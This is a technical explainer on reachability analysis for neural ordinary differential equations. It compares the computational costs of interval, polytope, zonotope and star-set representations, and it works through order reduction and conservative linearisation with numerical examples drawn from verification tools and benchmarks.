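# Reachability analysis of neural ODEs in higher state dimensions: the cost of zonotopes and polytopes, and what intervals lose

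## What does it mean to compute the reachable set of a neural ODE?

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Reachability analysis computes a set that provably contains every state the equation can lead to from a given set of starting states. Engineers want this set because they can use it to check that a system avoids unsafe states from every start. Simulations cannot prove this, because each one follows a single start and even a small range of starts contains infinitely many. Shapes that closely fit the reachable states require a lot of computation as the number of state variables grows, whereas boxes still require little but can be far too large.

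### The equation and its two uses

Written out, a neural ODE is

x' = f(x), with x(0) = u,

where the state x is a list of n real numbers, x' is its rate of change and u is the starting state. The function f is a neural network: a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and then (usually) applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh to every entry. The state dimension n is not the number of neurons in f. One common test case has f(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ with ten hidden neurons, but its state has only two entries, so n = 2.

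*TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) traces neural ODEs to work by Rico-Martínez and colleagues in 1992 and by Chen and colleagues in 2018. People now use them in two ways, which *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes because they need different checks. In the first use, the equation models a physical system or a time series. Time in the equation is real time, the user chooses how far ahead to look, and the whole path matters. In the second, a neural ODE replaces a stack of similar layers inside a larger network, often an image classifier. The designer fixes the integration time t_f before training, typically at 1, and only the final value x(t_f) goes on to the next layer. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) describes a planned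 example of the second use, in which a classifier on an underwater vehicle tells copepods (small crustaceans) from bubbles.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE, or GNODE, as a sequence of one or more layers in which at least one is a neural ODE and any others are ordinary network layers. A pure neural ODE is a GNODE with a single layer. A feedback loop between a neural controller and a plant (the machine under control) also fits the definition if a neural ODE models the plant. Unrolled over a fixed number of control steps, the loop becomes one long GNODE whose layers alternate between controller and plant. The analysis computes an output set for each layer and uses it as the input set for the next, so any over-approximation in an early layer carries into the later ones.

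### Reachable sets, tubes and soundness

Let Φ(t, u) be the state at time t of the solution that starts at u. The usual assumption is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes at most in proportion to its input, and this gives exactly one solution from each start. For an initial set X₀, the reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { Φ(t, u) : u in X₀ },

and the reachable tube over [0, t_f] is the union of R(t) over all times t in that interval. A classifier needs only R(t_f). A car that must keep its distance at every moment needs the tube.

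A simple example is a pure rotation, x₁' = −x₂ and x₂' = x₁, which is a neural ODE with one layer and no tanh. Suppose the initial set is the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. At t = π/4 the square has turned by 45 degrees, so R(π/4) is a diamond with corners at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The tube is the area that the square sweeps from t = 0 to t = π/4.

Because a tool cannot return R(t) exactly for most neural ODEs, it returns an over-approximation Ω, a set that contains R(t) and usually some unreachable states. A method is sound if Ω provably contains every reachable state. Soundness does not limit how many unreachable states Ω includes, so a method that always returned the entire plane would be sound but useless. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe their method as sound but incomplete because some points in the computed set may not be reachable from any starting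 point.

Some tools in the field are not sound in this sense. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability, the earliest method aimed at neural ODEs, and its successor GoTube compute sets that contain the trajectories with a confidence level the user picks. That may be acceptable for statistical assurance, but it is a different kind of guarantee, and any comparison of set sizes between a probabilistic tool and a sound one should account for the difference.

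### How a safety check uses the set

Suppose that in the rotation example every state with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 is unsafe. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the diamond is about 1.41, so the diamond contains no unsafe states, and a tool that returns it has proven the system safe. If the tool instead returns the smallest upright box around the diamond, the box includes the corner (1.41, 1.41), where x₁ + x₂ is about 2.83, which is unsafe. The check is then undecided, although the system is safe.

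If the unsafe region is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3, the box overlaps it again, but this time a real trajectory reaches it. The start (1, 0) ends at (0.71, 0.71), where the sum is 1.41. This trajectory proves the system unsafe, which the overlap alone could not do. TNODEV, the verifier that Sayed and colleagues built, therefore simulates some sample starts before it computes any set. It reports FALSIFIED if one of them ends in the unsafe region, SAFE if the over-approximation passes the check, and UNKNOWN if neither happens within the budget.

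The same scheme applies to image classifiers. The initial set contains all images that differ from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and the unsafe region contains all outputs in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Proving that the reachable set and the unsafe region are disjoint proves that no change of at most ε per pixel can alter the classification.

### Four ways to write down a set

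A computer needs a finite description of Ω. The table gives the relevant descriptions of the square and of the diamond the rotation turns it into (1.41 stands for √2 and 0.71 for 1/√2). Polytopes, bounded sets with flat faces, have two rows because they have two standard descriptions.

| Representation | Square | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (box) | lower bounds (−1, −1), upper bounds (1, 1) | not exact; smallest box has bounds −1.41 and 1.41 in both variables |
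| Polytope, by vertices | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, −1.41) |
| Polytope, by inequalities | −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 | −1.41 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.41, −1.41 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.41 |
| Zonotope | centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) | centre (0, 0), generators (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Star set | centre (0, 0), basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), coefficients between −1 and 1 | centre (0, 0), basis (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), same conditions on the coefficients |

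An interval stores one lower and one upper bound per variable, 2n numbers in all. It cannot represent dependence between x₁ and x₂, so even an exactly computed box around the diamond has twice the diamond's area. Zhang and Yap point out that, for initial value problems in general, even the exact interval hull (the smallest box around the reachable set) can be wider than the tolerance a user asks for because of the set's geometry.

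A polytope can represent the diamond exactly, whether it is described by its faces or its vertices. The two descriptions are equivalent, but in practice the choice matters because one can be much larger than the other. A box in n dimensions, for example, has 2n faces and 2ⁿ vertices.

A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding to a centre a sum of given vectors, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Rotating the centre and the generators rotates the zonotope. A zonotope's order is its number of generators divided by the dimension n; the square and the diamond both have order 1. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle, for instance, is not a zonotope.

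A star set has almost the same form as a zonotope, with basis vectors in place of generators, but any system of linear inequalities that keeps the set bounded can constrain its coefficients. Adding the condition α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 to the star set for the square cuts off one corner, and no zonotope can describe the remaining shape. Such inequalities are useful for ordinary network layers with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. When a neuron's input range includes both negative and positive values, the neural network verification tool NNV 2.0 adds inequalities of this kind to bound the neuron's output.

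The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA, a general reachability library, works mainly with zonotopes. TNODEV and the older toolbox TIRA use intervals. NNV 2.0 follows the scheme of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, using star sets for ordinary layers and linear neural ODEs, and CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear neural ODEs.

### Why a nonlinear f rules out the exact set

When f has no activation function, it reduces to f(x) = Ax + b, and the solution is x(t) = Mx(0) + c, where M is the matrix exponential exp(At) and c is a vector that depends only on A, b and t. (A single matrix exponential gives both M and c if one first appends b to A as an extra column and adds a row of zeros underneath.) A map of this form sends straight edges to straight edges, so the image of a polytope is also a polytope, which star sets can represent exactly.

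A tanh in f bends the edges. For example, if x₁' = 0 and x₂' = tanh(x₁), then after one unit of time each point (x₁, x₂) of the same square as before has moved to (x₁, x₂ + tanh(x₁)). The flat top edge has become an S-shaped curve from (−1, 0.24) to (1, 1.76), which no finite list of vertices, inequalities or generators describes. We can still write down the solution in this example, but for a typical network Φ has no such formula, and a numerical solver only approximates one trajectory at a time.

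Solutions from different starting states never meet, so the map from start to end state is invertible and continuous in both directions. The exact reachable set is therefore a continuously deformed copy of the initial set, with no tears or new holes. The boundary of the initial set also maps onto the boundary of the reachable set, which Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) use in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*. But the boundary still has infinitely many points, and there is no formula for where they go, so the tools enclose it as well. The same obstacle appears in discrete time, where *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats exact reachable sets as intractable for nonlinear systems under neural control and computes over-approximations instead.

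### Two measures of tightness

Tightness is how little Ω exceeds the true reachable set. The true set is unknown, so experiments use substitutes, and the two used here have different limitations.

Sayed and colleagues evaluate TNODEV using the geometric mean width, μ(Ω) = Vol(Ω)^(1/n), which is the side length of an n-dimensional cube with the same volume as Ω. The diamond has area 4 and a μ of 2, while the box around it has area 8 and a μ of 2.83. Taking the n-th root makes values comparable across dimensions but makes differences in volume look smaller. If one set has 1.5 times the μ of another, its volume is 2.25 times as large for n = 2 and about 130 times as large for n = 12.

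The measure is also biased against star sets because of how it handles volume. It uses the exact volume of boxes and zonotopes, but finding the exact volume of a general polytope takes too much computation in higher dimensions, so a star set is assigned the volume of the smallest box around it. A star set that represents the diamond exactly would then score 2.83, no better than the box. The bias is largest when the reachable set lies at an angle to the axes.

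The other measure is an area ratio, the area of Ω's projection onto two state variables divided by a reference area. Values near 1 indicate a tight set. In their mixed-monotonicity work, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel apply it to the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and (x₄, x₅) of a five-dimensional system. These projections may not show a dependence between x₁ and x₅. One of the reported ratios is also slightly below 1. A sound set contains the exact set, so its projection cannot have a smaller area. Either that set is unsound or the reference area is not the exact one. The ratios are therefore safer for ranking methods on one projection than for measuring absolute excess.

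### The recurring test systems

A small group of systems appears again and again in the experiments.

| System | State dimension n | Dynamics | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | Ax + b | rotation with a computable exact answer |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | rotation with curved reachable sets |
| Fixed-point attractor (FPA) | 5 | τx + W tanh(x), τ = −10⁻⁶ | recurrent network with an equilibrium |
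| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | 8 | motion of two cars plus a small network, with or without tanh | plant in a loop with a separate neural controller |
| Cartpole | 12 | laws of motion plus a recurrent network | nonlinear system with more variables |
| MNIST classifiers | 676 and 1,690 | Ax + b | robustness of a GNODE to changes in the image |

In the fixed-point attractor, the first two columns of W are zero, so x₁ and x₂ do not affect the other three variables. The cruise-control problem starts with a lead car braking at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the car behind must stay back by at least 10 m plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. Its controller has five hidden layers and acts every 0.1 seconds. Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, has four physical variables and eight internal controller variables. Its right-hand side combines physics with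 a network, so it is a neural ODE only in a loose sense.

The MNIST classifiers take 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Convolutional layers shrink each image to a 13 by 13 grid with 4 or 10 channels, so the ODE block has 676 or 1,690 state variables. A final layer turns the block's output into ten scores. These state dimensions are by far the largest in the table, but the ODE block is linear. The largest nonlinear system in the table has 12 state variables, so success on the classifiers is little evidence of how a method would perform on a nonlinear neural ODE of comparable size.

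Manzanas Lopez and colleagues add two families of models to vary the state dimension. One is a damped oscillator whose ODE block has two, three or four state variables. The other consists of six randomly generated GNODEs, each containing two nonlinear neural ODEs, with state dimensions from two in the smallest model to five in the largest.

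## Which set operations become expensive as the dimension grows?

A reachability tool moves its set forward through many short time steps and applies the same few operations in each. The computation time for some operations grows as a power of the state dimension n, and for others it grows exponentially. How the tool represents the set can determine which kind of growth an operation has. When n doubles from 12 to 24, n³ rises from 1,728 to 13,824, whereas 2ⁿ rises from 4,096 to about 16.8 million. The operations that propagate a zonotope have the slower, polynomial growth, although the complaint that zonotopes scale poorly with dimension could refer to either kind.

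### The operations and their costs

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, write a simplified time step as

X_new = MX ⊕ E.

Here X is the current set, M is the matrix that advances a linear approximation of f by one step, and E is a set that covers the error of that approximation. The sign ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all points x + e with x from one set and e from the other. Each step therefore needs a linear map and a Minkowski sum. The tool also needs bounding boxes, for instance to estimate E, and half-space checks. A half-space check, such as the earlier one against x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, finds the largest value of a weighted sum a·x over the set and compares it with a limit.

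The table lists the computational complexity of each operation, without constant factors, for sets with m faces, r vertices or p generators. LP stands for linear program, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. Several entries follow the comparison of set representations in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021). The others follow from the definitions.

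| Operation | Box | Polytope, by inequalities | Polytope, by vertices | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2n | m(n + 1) | rn | n(p + 1) |
| Linear map | n², result re-enclosed in a box | n³ + mn², if M has an inverse | rn² | n²p |
| Minkowski sum | n | exponential in the worst case | r₁r₂n | n, plus storage of both generator lists |
| Bounding box | none needed | 2n LPs | rn | np |
| Half-space check | n | one LP | rn | np |
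| Containment in a set of the same kind | 2n comparisons | one LP per outer face | one LP per inner vertex | coNP-hard |
| Intersection | n | join the two lists | exponential in the worst case | usually not a zonotope |
| Volume | n | exponential with exact methods | exponential with exact methods | C(p, n) determinants |

Every entry for boxes is polynomial in n. Entries in the other columns may grow faster than they appear to, because m, r and p may themselves grow with n. For example, rn is exponential in n when r = 2ⁿ.

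Boxes generally lose precision under a linear map M, because the image of a box is usually a tilted shape and the tool replaces it with the smallest box around it. If the original box has centre c and half-widths h, the new box has centre Mc and half-widths |M|h, where |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. This takes about 2n² multiplications, but it adds unreachable states, and how many depends on the system.

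### Why polytopes explode

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ vertices, because each vertex is a choice of one of the two bounds for every variable. For cartpole (n = 12), the box has 24 faces and 4,096 vertices. For the smaller of the two MNIST classifiers (n = 676), it has 1,352 faces and about 3 × 10²⁰³ vertices, more than any computer could store.

A list of vertices is sometimes shorter than a list of inequalities. The set |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, which is a diamond in two dimensions, has 2n vertices but 2ⁿ faces. Converting from one description to the other can take exponential time because the output can be exponentially long.

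A linear map M is easy to apply to a polytope. If the polytope is stored as vertices, the tool multiplies each vertex by M. If it is stored as inequalities, the tool substitutes x = M⁻¹y into each one, which requires M to be invertible. A matrix exponential is always invertible, so this substitution works for a time step of a linear neural ODE, but it fails for an ordinary network layer whose weight matrix is singular or not square.

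The Minkowski sum of two polytopes takes much more computation as the dimension grows. For the square and the diamond from the rotation example, a tool that uses vertices adds each corner of the square to each corner of the diamond, which gives 16 candidate points. Eight are the corners of an octagon, and the other eight lie inside it. In n dimensions, if both sets are boxes or linear images of boxes, each has 2ⁿ vertices and the tool forms 2²ⁿ pairs, or about 16.8 million at n = 12. If both sets are upright boxes in that dimension, their sum is a box with only 4,096 vertices.

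The sum of two polytopes is also hard to compute when they are stored as inequalities. In two dimensions, every edge of the sum is parallel to an edge of one of the original sets, so the tool can collect the edges from the two lists. In three dimensions, an edge of one set and an edge of the other can together span a face that is parallel to no face of either set. In higher dimensions, many combinations of lower-dimensional parts of the two sets can produce new faces, and the inequalities do not list those parts. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) cites a proof by Tiwary that even deciding whether a given polytope is the sum of two others is NP-complete when all three are given as inequalities, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

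Intersection, by contrast, is easier with inequalities than with vertices. A tool that uses inequalities only has to join the two lists, while a tool that uses vertices has to convert to inequalities and back. An analysis that needs both sums and intersections therefore cannot avoid the computationally demanding conversion by choosing one description at the start.

### Why propagating a zonotope stays polynomial

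A zonotope is a polytope that can have a very large number of faces. Suppose a zonotope in n dimensions has p generators, any n of which are linearly independent (general position). Each facet, a face of dimension n − 1, is then parallel to exactly n − 1 generators, which fix its orientation. Each choice of n − 1 generators gives two opposite facets, so the zonotope has 2·C(p, n − 1) facets, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from p.

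The next table compares this count with the work needed for a linear map, for zonotopes of order 10. The last column gives the number of determinants in the exact volume formula.

| n | p | Numbers in the generators, np | Multiplications in a linear map, n²p | Facets | Determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 190 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 | 460,600 | 2,118,760 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 17,280 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

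Listing the facets of the zonotope with n = 12 would take about 27 days at a billion facets per second. A reachability tool never lists them. To apply M, it multiplies the centre and each generator by M. To add another zonotope, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. Both rules are exact. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules to pass zonotopes through the linear layers of a network. For the nonlinear layers, the method has to enclose the result, because the image of a zonotope under a nonlinear function is generally not a zonotope.

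The half-space check does not need the facets either. The largest value of a·x over a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_p is

a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·g_p|,

because each generator has its own factor between −1 and 1, and the maximum sets each factor to whichever end increases the sum. For the diamond with generators (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 1.41 + 0 = 1.41, as before. The bounding box comes from the same formula with a pointing along each axis, so its half-widths are the sums of the absolute values of the generators' entries.

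At a fixed order ρ, the number of generators is p = ρn, so a linear map takes about ρn³ multiplications, and doubling the dimension multiplies that number by eight. This is manageable for the nonlinear systems in the experiments, which have at most 12 state variables, but the growth eventually becomes a burden. For the larger MNIST classifier, with n = 1,690, one map takes about 4.8 billion multiplications at order 1 and ten times as many at order 10.

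Althoff and colleagues say that the standard methods are typically not enough for linear systems with more than 1,000 state variables. They describe remedies that either approximate the dynamics in a smaller subspace or split the system into subsystems, where the variables of the other subsystems are treated as bounded inputs. Splitting the system into single variables is equivalent to computing with intervals.

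### Where the hardness returns

Two questions about zonotopes remain hard. One is the exact volume, which equals

2ⁿ · Σ |det(g_i₁, …, g_iₙ)|,

where the sum runs over all C(p, n) ways to choose n of the p generators. The diamond has two generators, so the sum has one term and gives an area of 4. The zonotope with n = 12 and order 10 needs about 10¹⁶ terms.

Experiments often measure a set's volume, although propagation does not need it. In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff can compare their sets with the original volume only in low dimensions, and switch to a relative measure in higher ones. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) reports volume ratios only for the lower-dimensional cases, for the same reason. Krsmanović and colleagues substitute the volume of the bounding box in their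 cost estimate, which they say slightly favours methods that box generators.

The geometric mean width that Sayed and colleagues use for TNODEV also depends on this volume. For cartpole, computing the volume exactly requires about 2.7 million determinants for a zonotope of order 2, which is feasible, but too many at order 10.

Checking whether one zonotope contains another is also hard. A tool might do this to prove that a system stays safe indefinitely, by showing that the reachable set has returned to a region already explored. If the outer set is given as inequalities, the tool needs one half-space check per inequality, which makes the problem polynomial, according to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026). But a high-order zonotope has too many facets to write down as inequalities, so this method is impractical for it.

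Kulmburg and Althoff (2021) showed that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-hard, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Froese and colleagues then ask whether the problem is hard only because n can be large. They use a link between zonotopes and neural networks. For two zonotopes with the same centre, the first lies inside the second exactly when its half-space value Σ|a·g_j| is at most that of the second in every direction a. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). Subtracting the second half-space value from the first therefore gives a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input a, and containment fails exactly when this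 network has a positive output for some a.

They use this link to show that any exact algorithm needs time of about p raised to a power proportional to n, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (a common conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability is). Listing all the vertices takes about this long, so it is essentially optimal.

*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate containment to every desired accuracy in time polynomial in both the input size and the inverse of the error, even for zonotopes of order 2. Tools can instead use sufficient conditions, such as the linear ones in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Meeting such a condition proves containment, but containment may still hold when the condition fails.

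None of this affects an ordinary safety check over a finite time, as long as the unsafe region comes as inequalities.

### Order reduction by Girard's method

A Minkowski sum is quick to compute, but it lengthens the list of generators, which slows later operations. If each step adds an error box with n generators, the order rises by one per step, so a zonotope that starts at order 1 has order 1,001 after 1,000 steps. Althoff and colleagues point out that total time and memory then grow with the square of the number of steps. Nonlinear operations can add generators even faster. The enclosure that Kranzlmüller and colleagues use for the inner product of two zonotopes with p generators each has p² + 2p generators.

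Order reduction replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. In *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues describe a scheme in which the tool does this at the end of each time step, after adding the error set.

Girard's method is the simplest common choice. To reach order ρ, it keeps (ρ − 1)n generators and encloses the rest in a box, which adds n new ones. For example, the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the five generators in the table below has order 2.5. To reduce it to order 2, the method keeps two generators and encloses the other three in a box.

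It first scores each generator by summing the absolute values of its entries and subtracting the largest of them. The score is zero for a generator parallel to an axis, which a box can represent exactly.

| Generator | Sum of absolute entries | Largest entry | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | 3 | keep |
| (−2, 3) | 5 | 3 | 2 | keep |
| (2, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | box |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | box |
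| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | box |

The half-width of the box in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute entries of the last three generators in that coordinate, which gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The method replaces these three generators with (3, 0) and (0, 4). The reduced zonotope has generators (4, 3), (−2, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 4).

The area, computed with the determinant formula, rises from 236 to 288, or 22%. The bounding box keeps its half-widths of 9 and 10 because boxing preserves the sums of absolute entries. The set grows only in oblique directions. For instance, the largest value of x₁ + x₂ rises from 13 to 15, so a tool could prove x₁ + x₂ ≤ 14 before the reduction but not after it. The next linear map can turn this excess into the axis directions. After a 45-degree rotation, the half-width of the bounding box in x₂ is 10.6 for the reduced set and 9.2 for the original.

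Scott's method picks n generators that form a basis and stretches them to absorb the surplus ones. This creates no new generators, so the method has to remove only one generator here instead of three. Suppose the basis is (4, 3) and (−2, 3) and the surplus generator is (0, 2), which equals 2/9 of the first basis vector plus 4/9 of the second. The method lengthens the two basis vectors by these fractions and leaves (2, −1) and (1, 1) unchanged.

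The area rises by only 4%, and the largest value of x₁ + x₂ stays at 13. But the half-width in x₁ grows from 9 to 10.8, so the check x₁ ≤ 10 passes after Girard's reduction and fails after Scott's. A set with a smaller volume can therefore be less useful for a particular check.

Without order reduction, halving the time step shrinks the error for a linear system. Althoff and colleagues say that this generally no longer holds when every step includes a reduction, because the reduction errors accumulate in a wrapping effect. For linear systems with constant coefficients, the tool can avoid this by reordering the computation so that it never applies a map to the growing sum. Wetzlinger and colleagues write that no algorithm for nonlinear systems is free of wrapping. They reduce the order as far as a bound on the added error allows, measured as the distance between the sets before and after reduction,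 whereas a fixed order limits the computation in each step but not this error.

### Reduction methods in higher dimensions

Kopetzki and colleagues compared reduction methods on random zonotopes, with 100 samples for each combination of dimension and order. They reduced each zonotope to order 1 and took the n-th root of the ratio of reduced to original volume, where n is the dimension. For an initial order of 6, the box method (Girard's method at order 1) averaged 1.33 in three dimensions and 1.67 in six, or about 2.3 and 21 times the original volume. Reducing to order 1 is the most extreme case, so a tool that works at order 10 or 20 would enlarge the set much less in each step.

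Better methods exist, but most do not scale. In six dimensions at order 6, an exhaustive search over all choices of n generators as a basis averaged 1.45. It took 556 seconds per zonotope, while the box method took less than a millisecond. A numerical optimiser that minimises the volume directly reached 1.39 in about three seconds, but it took 24 seconds in 15 dimensions at order 5. Even the optimiser is slow for a reachability tool, which may have to reduce hundreds of sets.

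From 20 dimensions upwards, only the box method and one based on principal component analysis (PCA) had acceptable running times. The PCA method aligns the coordinate axes with the main directions of the generators before it computes the box. In 60 dimensions at order 10, it took about four milliseconds, and the n-th root of its volume was 0.92 times the box method's. Kopetzki and colleagues call the improvement slight, although a ratio of 0.92 in 60 dimensions means the volume was less than a hundredth of the box method's. At order 30, the improvement was smaller, with a ratio of 0.98.

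Unlike random zonotopes, real reachable sets may not have generators in all directions. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared reduction methods along the trajectories of a pendulum that can hit a wall. The geometry of the sets affected the volume error more than the choice of method did.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested methods inside complete reachability runs, on eleven nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20. Their own method, RAZeR, chooses whether to box or absorb each surplus generator based on the effect of the next linear map M. The estimated penalty for boxing a generator g is the sum of the entries of |M||g| minus the sum of the entries of |Mg|. For example, if M rotates by 45 degrees, the penalty is 2.83 − 1.41 = 1.41 for (1, 1) and zero for (2, 0).

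RAZeR gave tighter final sets than the established methods in almost all scenarios but took about 10% longer on average. In some runs with an established method, the set grew so fast that the analysis failed. RAZeR did worse on two groups of benchmarks, and its developers attribute this to poor predictions of the next map. They measured tightness by the widths of the final bounding box, so the results do not show how the sets compare in oblique directions.

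### What star sets and polynomial zonotopes add

Applying a linear map M to a star set takes the same amount of computation as applying it to a zonotope, because M acts on the centre and the basis vectors and leaves the conditions on the coefficients unchanged. The star set needs more computation when the tool calculates bounds. In the star set for the square with the added condition α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 1. The formula with absolute values would give 2, because it sets both coefficients to 1, which violates the condition. The tool has to solve a linear program instead, and a full bounding box requires 2n of them. For the smaller MNIST classifier, this means 1,352 linear programs, each with as many unknowns as the star set has basis vectors.

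Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use constrained zonotopes, a special case of star sets in which a zonotope's factors must satisfy linear equations. These sets can represent any bounded convex polytope. Their Minkowski sums and intersections can be computed exactly by stacking matrices, which avoids the rapid growth that these operations cause in ordinary polytopes. The matrices still grow, however. In Zhang and Xu's method, enclosing the output of a ReLU network with M neurons in a single set can add as many as 4M variables and 3M equations. Computing the exact output instead can produce a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of neurons and layers.

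Constrained zonotopes therefore need reduction too, and reducing them takes more computation than Girard's method. Rego and Silvestre, in *A Novel and Efficient Order Reduction for both Constrained Convex Generators*, note that a real-time state estimator has to keep its sets small enough for the reduction to finish within one sampling period.

Stars with linear conditions still have flat faces, so they cannot match the curved edges that tanh produces. Polynomial zonotopes can match some of them, because they multiply the generators by products of the factors as well as by single factors. The computation needed for their linear maps and Minkowski sums grows at the same rates as for ordinary zonotopes. Althoff and colleagues give the complexity of a quadratic map as order n⁴, so doubling the dimension multiplies the computation for that operation by 16.

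## Why does a neural right-hand side make each time step costly, and how fast do running times grow?

For a nonlinear neural ODE, the tool has to compute a new error set E for the formula X_new = MX ⊕ E in every time step. A general-purpose tool does this by bounding the n³ second derivatives of f, and this work grows polynomially with n. In one 2022 experiment, the running time was thirteen times as long with four state variables as with two, but other experiments show differences just as large between systems of the same dimension.

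### One step of conservative linearisation

CORA can compute E by conservative linearisation, which Wetzlinger and colleagues give as an algorithm. The numbers below come from applying it to the smallest possible example, x' = tanh(x), which has one state variable and one neuron. The current set is the interval [0.4, 0.6] and the time step is 0.1.

1. The tool chooses a point x* to linearise around. It takes the centre of the set and moves it half a time step along f, which gives x* = 0.5 + 0.05 · tanh(0.5) = 0.523.
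2. It linearises f at x*. The value there is 0.480 and the slope is 0.770, so f(x) ≈ 0.480 + 0.770(x − 0.523). With n variables, the slope becomes the Jacobian, an n × n matrix A of partial derivatives.
3. It propagates the set through the linear system. The growth factor is exp(0.770 · 0.1) = 1.080, or the matrix exponential exp(AΔt) in general. The set moves to [0.440, 0.656], and the linear trajectories stay within [0.4, 0.656] during the step.
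4. It guesses how far f can differ from its linear approximation. It has to guess because the error depends on which states the system visits, and these depend on the error. A guess of 0.005 shifts the trajectories by about 0.0005 at most.
5. It checks the guess. By Taylor's theorem, the difference is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared distance from x*. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value and the largest distance is 0.133, so the bound is 0.0069. This is more than 0.005, so the guess fails. The tool enlarges it by a fixed factor and tries again. With a guess of 0.01 the bound is still 0.0069, and the tool accepts it.
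6. It adds the effect of the error. A difference of up to 0.0069 in x' over 0.1 time units shifts the final state by up to 0.0007, so the new set is [0.4393, 0.6568]. In n dimensions, an error box adds up to n generators.
7. It reduces the order of the zonotope and starts the next step.

The exact reachable set in this example is [0.4397, 0.6556], so the computed interval is less than 1% too wide. For a reachable tube, the tool also needs a set that covers all times within the step. Wetzlinger and colleagues take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step, then enlarge it to allow for trajectories that curve in between.

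The error depends strongly on the width of the set. Doubling the width of the starting interval from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.7] raises the bound in item 5 from 0.0069 to 0.023. Shortening the time step towards zero only lowers the bound for [0.4, 0.6] to about 0.004, because the ends of the interval are still 0.1 from the centre. To reduce it further, the tool has to split the set or use a more precise approximation. Splitting along one variable doubles the number of sets, so splitting along all n variables multiplies it by 2ⁿ.

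### What the network adds to the step

For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of tanh at each neuron. It has n² entries. The second derivative of the i-th output with respect to x_j and x_k is

Σ_l (W₂)_il · tanh″(z_l) · (W₁)_lj · (W₁)_lk,

where z_l is the input to neuron l and the sum runs over all hidden neurons. There are n³ of these derivatives, or 1,728 at n = 12. Almost half are duplicates, because the order of j and k does not matter. The tool needs a lower and an upper bound on each one over all states that the system may visit during the step. The number of hidden neurons therefore affects the running time even though it does not affect n.

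Equations from physics or chemistry often have far fewer second derivatives to bound than neural networks do. For example, the Laub–Loomis model of enzyme activity is a benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), which compares reachability tools. The model has seven state variables, and its only nonlinear terms are four products of two variables, so only eight of its 343 second derivatives are nonzero, and those eight are constants. In a fully connected tanh network with seven inputs and seven outputs, all 343 are usually nonzero and change with the state.

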